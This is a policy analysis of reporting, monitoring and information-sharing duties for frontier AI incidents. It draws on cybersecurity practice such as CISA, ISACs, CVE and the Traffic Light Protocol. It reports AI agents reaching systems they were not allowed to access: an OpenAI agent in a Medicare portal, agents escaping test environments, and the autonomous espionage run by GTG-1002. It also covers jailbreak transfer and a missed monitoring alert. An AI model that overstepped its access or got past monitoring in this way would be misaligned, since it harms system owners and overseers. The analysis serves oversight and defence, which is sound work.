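Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its security staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it. They started validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September. That day the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September,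 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small news site's summary of press reports and OpenAI's statements.

Some of this was foreseeable. *Management of Cyber Security Incidents*, a 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office, had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in its timing and method. It also found that the government's incident procedures worked for malicious attacks but did not help officials recognise something new, so officials were slow to consider what the event meant beyond one agency's website.

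A reporting rule therefore has to name a recipient that monitors reports at all hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre does, and would have been a better address than a public inbox. SB 53 and the EU code each name one authority, but a report to Sacramento or Brussels does not by itself reach a government agency in Canberra whose server is vulnerable. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system should have to report it to the system's owner, the named authority and the cyber agency of the owner's country.

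That copy would also help with a second problem. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Each saw only its own part. OpenAI explained the date of the last notice by saying that the activity at the institute had not met its disclosure thresholds, because the agents seemed to have retrieved public data and their separate attempts to get round access controls had failed. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's public post did not set out those thresholds. Without a legal definition, OpenAI decided whether the target of its own agents' attempts needed to know.

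### Detection needs its own duties

Some cyber laws also address the delay before an incident is detected, which reporting deadlines don't cover. Since May 2023, Germany has required operators of critical infrastructure to run systems that detect attacks. India's 2022 cyber rules, which set the six-hour deadline, also require organisations to keep system logs for a rolling 180 days.

Detection can improve a great deal over time. In the cases Mandiant investigates, the median time that intruders spend in a victim's network before anyone notices fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Better monitoring explains part of the fall, but some of it comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to get paid. The figure is only loosely comparable with OpenAI's 54 days, because Mandiant's cases involve outside intruders and OpenAI was looking for its own agents. If anything, OpenAI's job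 should be easier, since a developer has the full record of what its agent did.

Nobody can read billions of runs, and OpenAI looked back through them only after the Hugging Face breach had shown what to look for. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, so monitoring that covered only hacking tests would have missed it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security, who thinks other organisations should assume that they too cannot see what their agents do without dedicated monitoring while the agents run. Sharma's employer has a commercial interest in this advice, but the dates of the Medicare incident support it.

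Monitoring has worked in a comparable setting. On July 28, while AISI was testing OpenAI models, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI reports that AISI stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That is evidence of a fast response, but the hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before the alert.

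A monitoring duty could require developers to keep complete records of every agent run that has internet access, search those records for signs of unauthorised access within a fixed period, and give a named person the power to stop a run. With a one-week search period and a 72-hour reporting deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by 29 June, 73 days earlier than it did, if the search had identified it. The 72-hour deadline alone would have brought the report forward by 26 days.

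The condition in that calculation is hard to meet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's hacking test, but the staff on call let the run continue. A search also finds only the patterns somebody thought to include, and an agent reading files through a badly secured public page can look much like an ordinary visitor. An authority would have to test the monitoring, for instance by planting simulated break-ins among the runs and counting how many the developer's tools find.

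Privacy is another limit. Keeping and searching records of internal tests affects nobody outside the company except the owners of any system the agent enters. But requiring companies to keep customers' conversations for a long time would create a store of sensitive material that thieves would want. A duty confined to internal runs would cover most of the known break-ins, since they mostly happened in testing and research.

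Requiring companies to search their records every week would also remove the incentive to monitor less, since they could no longer delay discovery by leaving the records unread.

Australia may move partly in this direction. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Besides quick notification, ministers are considering requirements for security controls at every stage of development and for independent evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on press coverage. The security controls could include monitoring, but none of the announced obligations mentions a deadline for finding an incident. The rapid review asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound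 reporting, and the legislation is planned for 2027.

### Early reports and wrong reports

Companies often argue that they should investigate before reporting, because what they know in the first few days tends to change. This argument has some merit. Hugging Face corrected its account of the Modal intrusion after publishing it. The facts of the Medicare case were still in dispute months after the event. The Prime Minister said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", while the news site The Record found that a 2025 upgrade had opened the portal to guest users, so the agent may have been using a route that the site offered. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told The Record that it was still unclear whether the event was a hack. A premature report can also start a political argument about claims that turn out to be wrong.

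The American securities rule led to a milder version of this problem. After it took effect in December 2023, some companies disclosed incidents under the heading for material ones before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 the official in charge asked companies to use another heading in such cases, so that investors could tell serious incidents from the rest.

Staged reports answer most of the objection, because the first report needs to contain only what the company already knows. By 12 August OpenAI's team could presumably have given the address of the portal, the date, and the fact that an agent had got the server to run instructions without a password. That is enough for the owner to look at the right logs. The email of 10 September added that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. Such a statement takes time to support, so it belongs in the second report.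 According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had aimed to send a detailed account once the investigation was complete, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes more generally that it should have handled its response better.

Staged reporting works only if a company can correct its first report without being punished for the mistake. SB 53 lets developers file amended reports but has no short early-warning stage, so a developer has good reason to spend the full 15 days on the first one. The agency should mark early warnings as unverified and keep them out of public statements. It should also act on them while they are still incomplete, which Services Australia was slow to do.

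Staged reporting does not reduce the number of reports, so developers would still need to report blocked attempts as periodic totals and reserve the short deadline for cases where an agent has reached someone else's system.

### Why organisations stay silent

Reporting deadlines also depend on the people who know about an incident being willing to comply. Evidence from cyber security suggests that many are not, although unreported incidents are hard to count. The best measurement comes from the FBI, which secretly entered the Hive ransomware gang's network in July 2022 and watched it for about six months, so it could see victims who had not come forward. When the operation ended, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. This was one gang, with victims in many countries, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

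Unreported cases may also be the more serious ones. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that others revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% when the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% when others had revealed it. The researchers took this as a sign that managers withhold the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing companies for the concealment, so the gap probably overstates the difference in severity.

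A legal duty backed by penalties brings in more reports. The UK's data protection regulator received about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017. In May 2018 European law made reporting compulsory within 72 hours, under threat of large fines, and the regulator received about 14,000 reports in the following year. Publicity around the new law must have contributed to the rise, and so did caution. In the first months, about a third of the organisations that phoned the regulator's breach line concluded after talking to staff that they had nothing reportable.

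Reporting also takes companies time and effort. In 2023 a council of US agencies counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for the reports that companies must file under NIS2 and several other laws. AI developers are beginning to face the same problem, with different forms and deadlines in California, New York and the EU, and perhaps soon from the US federal government and Australia. It would be much easier to agree on one form now than after each office has built its own system.

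CISA's revised form, released on 9 November 2026, is a small example of how to make reporting easier. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agency removed duplicate questions and that a response should take about 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. Anyone can file without signing in. Those who sign in can save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA, which gives them some chance of hearing back. The form also asks reporters to describe what they saw in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can connect reports from different victims. It is unknown whether the form leads to more reports, because it had been in use for less than a month at the beginning of December.

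An AI version would need different questions. The catalogue describes what an attacker does to a victim, and an agent's actions in someone else's network fit it fairly well. It has no terms for other details of the event, such as the agent's task, the limits it broke, whether its written reasoning shows that it knew the target was real, and which evaluator built the environment. Recording the evaluator would have linked the incidents in Irregular's tests.

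### Protecting what companies submit

Lawmakers have done more to address fear of lawsuits and regulators than any other reason companies stay silent. Under CIRCIA, regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a company's report, nobody can sue a company for having submitted one, and the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. These protections don't cover the incident itself, so a customer who lost data can still sue over the loss and prove it by other means. They also don't apply to information CISA obtains by subpoena, which gives companies a reason to report before CISA asks. For voluntary reports, Mascellino notes that an older programme for critical infrastructure information can already protect submissions from disclosure.

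Australia has had a similar "limited use" rule since 2024. It restricts how the government may use what a company tells the Australian Signals Directorate about a cyber incident, but does not make the company immune from investigation. The rapid review suggests exploring comparable protection for AI developers who report incidents and near misses.

A rule that stops regulators from using a report against the company that filed it is harder to justify for AI developers. The company protected by a cyber law is usually the victim, and the public has little interest in punishing it. An AI developer, however, may be reporting that its own agent broke into a hospital. If regulators could not use that report, the developer might escape consequences by confessing early, and the hospital would be right to object.

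American pilots can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could work for AI. A developer that promptly reported an agent's blocked escape attempt could expect no penalty for it, while a developer whose agent had harmed an outsider would get only CIRCIA's narrower protection, which covers the report itself. A developer that reported late would get neither.

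The penalties for not reporting would have to be large enough to make that bargain attractive. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued after the Medicare case that the largest AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. The Australian review asks officials to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, which would leave late reporting to other rules.

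Fines for failing to report also matter only if the authority finds out about the incident some other way. Hive's victims could stay silent because they did not know the FBI was watching, and a developer's internal test records are better hidden than a ransomware gang's. Employees who can read the logs are often the only people who could notice that the company has not filed a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers as well as creating a system for reporting harmful events, and SB 53 includes some whistleblower protections.

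## Sharing warnings among companies and governments

A report to an authority helps other organisations only if someone passes the useful part on to them. Cyber defenders have built channels for this, most of which depend on goodwill. Companies use these channels to warn each other and the government, often before anyone knows the full extent of an attack.

### How a cyber warning travels

Most critical infrastructure sectors in the United States have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). In 1998 the government began encouraging industries to set them up, and banks founded one of the first a year later. An ISAC's analysts receive warnings from members, remove whatever would identify the sender, add what they know from other sources and send the result to the other members.

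Suppose again that a water company finds an intruder in its network. Its staff can pass on a program the intruder left behind, the internet address that program contacts for instructions, and how the intruder got in, which was through a maintenance account protected only by a password. According to INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security industry, firms generally don't share intellectual property, personal data, the losses they suffered, or anything that would identify them if the message leaked. None of that would help another water company spot the same intruder.

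The company also decides how widely the warning may be shared, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that cyber agencies and ISACs around the world recognise. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
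| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but a member who ignores one can expect to receive less in future.

The water company marks its message AMBER. The ISAC's analysts recognise the address from another member's warning a week earlier, so they ask both companies for permission to circulate an anonymous version at GREEN. They put the address, and a fingerprint calculated from the program's contents, into STIX, a standard format that security software can read. Other members' firewalls then block the address automatically. The ISAC also tells CISA, which can compare the warning with reports from other sectors and publish a CLEAR advisory if the attack is widespread.

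The details that machines handle most easily also go out of date fastest. An attacker can switch to a new address in minutes, and a small change to a malicious program gives it a new fingerprint. Attackers' habits, such as looking for badly protected maintenance accounts, are harder to change, but a person has to read about them and act.

Some companies can help stop attacks on others. A cloud provider, for example, may be able to shut down the server that controls an intruder's malware. In 2021, CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) so that such providers, security firms, and government agencies could plan joint responses as well as exchange warnings.

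### CISA's automated programme

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service that began in 2016, is the best-documented test of large-scale sharing. It sends machine-readable indicators to federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners in real time.

In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, found that the number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The indicators fell largely because one federal agency stopped contributing, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data out of its own system. CISA had also stopped promoting the service in May 2022, and the inspectors never learned why. One major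 participant discovered the service only through its own research.

A year later, figures in the DHS Office of Inspector General's follow-up report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), showed an apparent recovery.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
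| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Most of the rebound came from one security platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection, so the total would collapse again if it left.

These figures count messages, so they give little idea of how many attacks the service prevented. The private participants the inspectors interviewed called it useful, but only ten of the 135 participants asked for their views had replied, and satisfied users were probably more likely to answer. CISA spends about $1 million a month running the service.

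In June 2024 an advisory committee called for changes to a key partnership between CISA and industry, apparently the JCDC, after participants had complained of mismanagement, slow action on tips and too few technical experts.

### The law that protects companies that share

Companies worry that a warning could be used against them in court, or that regulators will treat an exchange between competitors as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. Congress let the law's long-term authority expire at the end of September 2025 and has since renewed it through temporary spending laws. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years.

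The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and a House spending bill would extend it to 19 March. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

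The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen much change in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting. Daniel hears mainly from companies that already share, so he is better placed to judge the effect on them than on newcomers. The effect on newcomers matters more for frontier AI, because nearly all the sharing arrangements there are new.

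DHS has added to the uncertainty by replacing a council in which executives could discuss incidents with officials under legal protection. The charter of the new council, ANCHOR-CI, omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### What exists for AI

Industry runs the nearest thing frontier AI has to an ISAC. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and in March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, names six companies in the pilot: the four founders (with Google represented by Google DeepMind), Amazon and Meta. They exchange information of three kinds:

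- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the indicators that go with them
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and generating training data to close a known safety gap. This rule is probably hard to enforce, because a finding about what a rival's model can do would interest a product team as much as a safety team.

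The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its members but gives no figures. Outsiders therefore know less about it than about CISA's troubled programme, where inspectors counted the messages.

One use of the exchange has become public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have been sharing information through the Forum about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. All three lose money if a competitor copies their models, so this is the easiest kind of warning to share. Their cooperation on distillation doesn't show that they would be as open about their own embarrassing failures.

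The brief mainly argues that people confuse sharing with reporting and response. Sharing is continuous, runs in every direction and helps everyone learn. Reporting follows a defined event, goes to an authority and supports oversight. Response is the work of containing an incident. The Medicare case supports the Forum's warning that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond, since OpenAI's email sat in an inbox.

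The Forum also argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary sharing, and that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report because members would then hold things back. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so these arguments need close examination. An authority needs to know about a near miss if only luck prevented the harm, even when the developer's competitors have already heard about it. The concern about triggers is easier to address, because a rule can tie the duty to the event itself, so that telling the exchange neither creates the duty nor fulfils it. A message to the exchange might still show when a developer knew of an incident, and so when its reporting clock started. Lawmakers could bar regulators from using the message as evidence while letting them prove the date from the company's own records.

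Government plans have moved slowly. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to set up an AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's AI centre (now CAISI) and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said the AI-ISAC was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA did publish a voluntary playbook in January 2025 for sharing AI security information through the JCDC (CISA, 2025).

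Others have since started or proposed channels of their own. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for a government "fusion center" for AI threats. CISA is not part of the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

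There is more agreement on the need for sharing than on who should meet it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. Among steps to improve AI security, these leaders ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers who wrote the paper work for the evaluator Irregular. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business, though it does not give information and incident sharing as an example.

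### Describing AI misuse in a shared vocabulary

Developers also warn everyone at once by publishing reports on how people misuse their models. These reports are of limited use to defenders if each company describes the misuse in its own words. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that CISA's new incident form uses, avoids this by giving every attacker technique a number. A security team that reads "T1003" in any warning knows that someone copied stored passwords out of an operating system and can look up how to detect it.

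Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied the catalogue to people who had used Anthropic's Claude models for hacking. They summarised what 832 accounts had done before Anthropic banned them between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the actions to the catalogue. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted existing entries, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's "tactics", the goals an attacker pursues at different stages. The most common activity was writing malicious software, which 560 accounts had done.

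The fit is close partly because the researchers chose accounts with enough recorded detail to map. It is still good evidence that a developer can describe misuse in terms that security teams already know. Standard terms also let researchers compare misuse over time. Anthropic's researchers found, for example, that creating malware became less common in the second half of the year, while searching a victim's network for accounts, a later step in an attack, became more common.

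The most dangerous case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group it calls GTG-1002 had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry an attack through from reconnaissance to data theft and make many of the decisions itself. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes course or picks targets on its own, so a warning that listed only the group's technique numbers would have made it look like dozens of less serious attackers.

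Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum score on its 0-to-100 risk scale. That alone is weak evidence that the catalogue missed something important, because the score partly measures how much the model contributed. The list of victims is better evidence.

Anthropic is talking to MITRE about adding categories that span multiple techniques. These categories would also be useful for control incidents, since the agents that entered Hugging Face chose their own target and route.

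### Where the transfer is harder

Anonymity protects companies less when there are few of them. In a sector with hundreds of members, an unsigned warning could have come from almost anyone. In the Forum's pilot, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five possible senders, and a mention of a particular coding tool could reveal which one it was. Unlike water companies in different regions, which hardly compete for customers, the pilot's members are direct competitors, so a developer that admits to a dangerous flaw gives its rivals a sales argument against it.

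Sharing among six companies also depends heavily on each of them. CISA's programme had well over a hundred participants, but it still lost most of its indicators when one contributor left.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to sharing warnings in frontier AI than in ordinary cyber security. The water company could describe its intruder without revealing how it treats water, but a developer that explains why a jailbreak worked may have to reveal how its safeguards are built, for instance whether a separate model screens requests and what that model looks for.

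Antitrust concerns depend on what companies share. The US antitrust agencies declared in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause problems, because the information is technical and has little to do with prices or output. Attackers' addresses and most jailbreaks fit that description. Test results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because competitors could learn from them what is coming and perhaps when. If developers agreed that a capability was too dangerous to release, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Daniel thinks the 2015 law's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like to add terms such as distillation attacks. Probably no definition of a cyber threat could cover a finding that a model is good at biology.

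Some indicators also lose their value when they reach another company. A network address that one company blocks is worth blocking at others, but a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere generated strings of text that broke the safeguards of openly available models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked for more than 80% of harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are out of date and the figures for current ones will differ, but the gap shows that a company has to test a shared jailbreak on its own models to learn whether it is dangerous.

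The most useful warning of summer 2026 would have applied directly to other developers. Irregular's test environments gave models internet access they were not supposed to have, and the same kind of fault affected several developers. A misconfigured test environment doesn't fit easily into any of the Forum's three categories, though a member could stretch "autonomy" to cover what the agents did there. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's public announcement. Nobody outside the Forum knows whether members also discussed the problem privately.

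Warnings about agents sometimes need to go to the possible source of an attack. When Hugging Face found an agent in its systems and couldn't tell whose it was, AI developers were best able to help because they could have searched their own logs for connections to Hugging Face. A channel to every major developer's security team could have let Hugging Face ask all of them at once, and the small number of major developers makes this easier. The channel would work only if developers had a duty to search and answer truthfully. Even if they all answered no, the agent could still have come from someone privately running an open-weight model.

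### Anonymous warnings and tiers of access

When companies fear exposure, the usual remedy is an intermediary that knows who sent each warning and removes the name. This gives weak protection when there are only six companies. The intermediary could wait until two members reported the same weakness and then send out one combined warning, which would work for slow-moving problems but would be too slow for an agent loose in someone's network. Adding members would improve anonymity, and evaluators, cloud providers and smaller developers would all have something to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum plans to add more AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. But each new member would also increase the risk of a working jailbreak leaking.

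Tiered access reduces that risk, and the Traffic Light Protocol already provides the labels. A developer could send the exact text of a jailbreak at RED to named safety staff at companies whose models might be vulnerable. All members could get a description of the method at AMBER, and companies that deploy agents could get advice at GREEN. The public could read about it once developers had fixed the problem. Deciding who belongs in the top tier is difficult. If only the largest developers qualified, smaller ones would learn of dangers later, and the exchange would give its founders a commercial advantage. Access to that tier should depend on whether a company can protect the information and has a model at risk.

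Members can also help each other while sharing less. A developer could describe a type of attack and let the others try it on their own models, which would show whether the attack carries over without revealing the developer's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Forum proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A company could use such a scale to tell others how bad a jailbreak is without showing them how to do it.

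Tiered access is the most practical of these remedies, because it needs no new law and security staff already know the rules. But none of the remedies gives a developer a reason to share bad news about its own agents. An authority that receives mandatory reports could partly make up for this by sending out anonymized warnings based on them, as CISA can with reports from victims.

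## Cataloguing known weaknesses

Software flaws have had standard names since 1999, long before attackers' techniques did. Defenders now have three more tools for deciding which flaws to fix first. With them, a company can often close off a route of attack before anyone uses it.

### Names, scores, forecasts and sightings

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2026-1731. MeriTalk reports that MITRE, the nonprofit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, launched CVE with federal sponsorship and government oversight, and that CISA now oversees it. More than 460 organisations, many of them software makers, can assign numbers. The basic record may hold little more than a description and the affected products, so NIST's National Vulnerability Database has traditionally added details such as a severity score.

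That score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates from 0 to 10 how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can reach it over a network, needs no account, and can then read, change or shut down the system. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS. The base score that most people quote is the same for every organisation and does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

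FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on past attempts updates the estimates daily.

The fourth tool is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which CISA has kept since 2021. It lists flaws that attackers have already used. To add a flaw, CISA needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear step that defenders can take. The catalogue held about 1,800 flaws in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

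### Ranking three flaws

Suppose a hospital learns of three flaws on the same morning. The figures are invented.

| Flaw in | CVSS | EPSS | In CISA's catalogue | Rank by severity alone | Rank by known exploitation, then severity | Rank by known exploitation, then EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program on the internal network | 9.8 | 1% | No | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Appointments website | 8.8 | 35% | No | 2 | 3 | 2 |
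| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | 90% | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the hospital went by severity alone, it would start with a program that outsiders can't reach and fix the gateway last, even though attackers are already exploiting that gateway elsewhere. Evidence of exploitation moves the gateway to the top. EPSS then moves the website ahead of the program, because attackers are much more likely to try the website.

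US civilian agencies now have to work in a similar way. In June 2026 CISA replaced two older orders with a directive that no longer requires agencies to prioritise by CVSS (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies consider whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. They have three days to fix the most dangerous combinations. They must also check whether someone has already broken in, since fixing the flaw rarely removes an intruder. Agencies have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines in every case.

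The catalogue lists only flaws that CISA has confirmed. The Next Web reported in summer 2026 that attackers had combined two flaws in LangFlow, a workflow tool, to steal credentials, and that neither had been added to the catalogue. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to leave unpatched.

### Report, fix, publish

Many flaws enter these systems through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms it and writes a fix, and the two agree on a publication date, so that customers learn of the flaw when they can act on it. Researchers usually set a deadline, because otherwise a maker could leave the flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45.

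A coordinator can step in when a product's maker doesn't answer or when one flaw affects many products. CISA moved this work to a new platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). In July, it had published guidance on disclosure programmes with the NSA and partners from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

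Publishing a weakness also helps attackers find it. An AI research agent working without human direction found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication and five more within a week. Most customers who install updates monthly would have installed the fix too late.

### A system under strain

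In April 2025 the government's contract with MITRE to run CVE nearly lapsed before CISA extended it by 11 months. Critics said this showed that the programme was a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). CISA says it remains committed to the programme. In June 2026 supporters planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would put CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*).

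*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count of new CVEs had passed 100,000 by 18 November, when forecasters in September had expected 96,000 for the whole year. AI tools that find flaws are a large part of the reason for the increase. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported by Greig (2026) of The Record. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is far below 1% of the total, which is why sorting matters so much. The true share will be higher, because evidence of exploitation often appears late.

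CISA's catalogue is growing too. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count of the public file by the small IT firm KBY Technologies, found 324 additions by 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July. About 71% of the 2026 additions have a 2026 CVE number, so attackers are mostly using recent flaws. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare old and patched versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed.

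Submissions to NIST's database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog has built up since early 2024. In 2025 NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have added details only to the records they consider most important, and they no longer routinely add their own severity score when the submitter has supplied one (NIST, 2026). NIST also set aside the backlog from before March 2026, to deal with if resources allow.

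CISA published a plan for better records in September, but it sets no targets or deadlines (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). A growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, according to Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers (cited in Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without that name, the hospital's scanner can't tell whether a record concerns anything the hospital runs.

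An AI catalogue would start with far fewer entries, but the same problem could arise if one office had to complete every record by hand. It would be safer to require the developer or researcher who submits an entry to fill in the important fields, and to have the office check a sample.

### What an AI catalogue would hold

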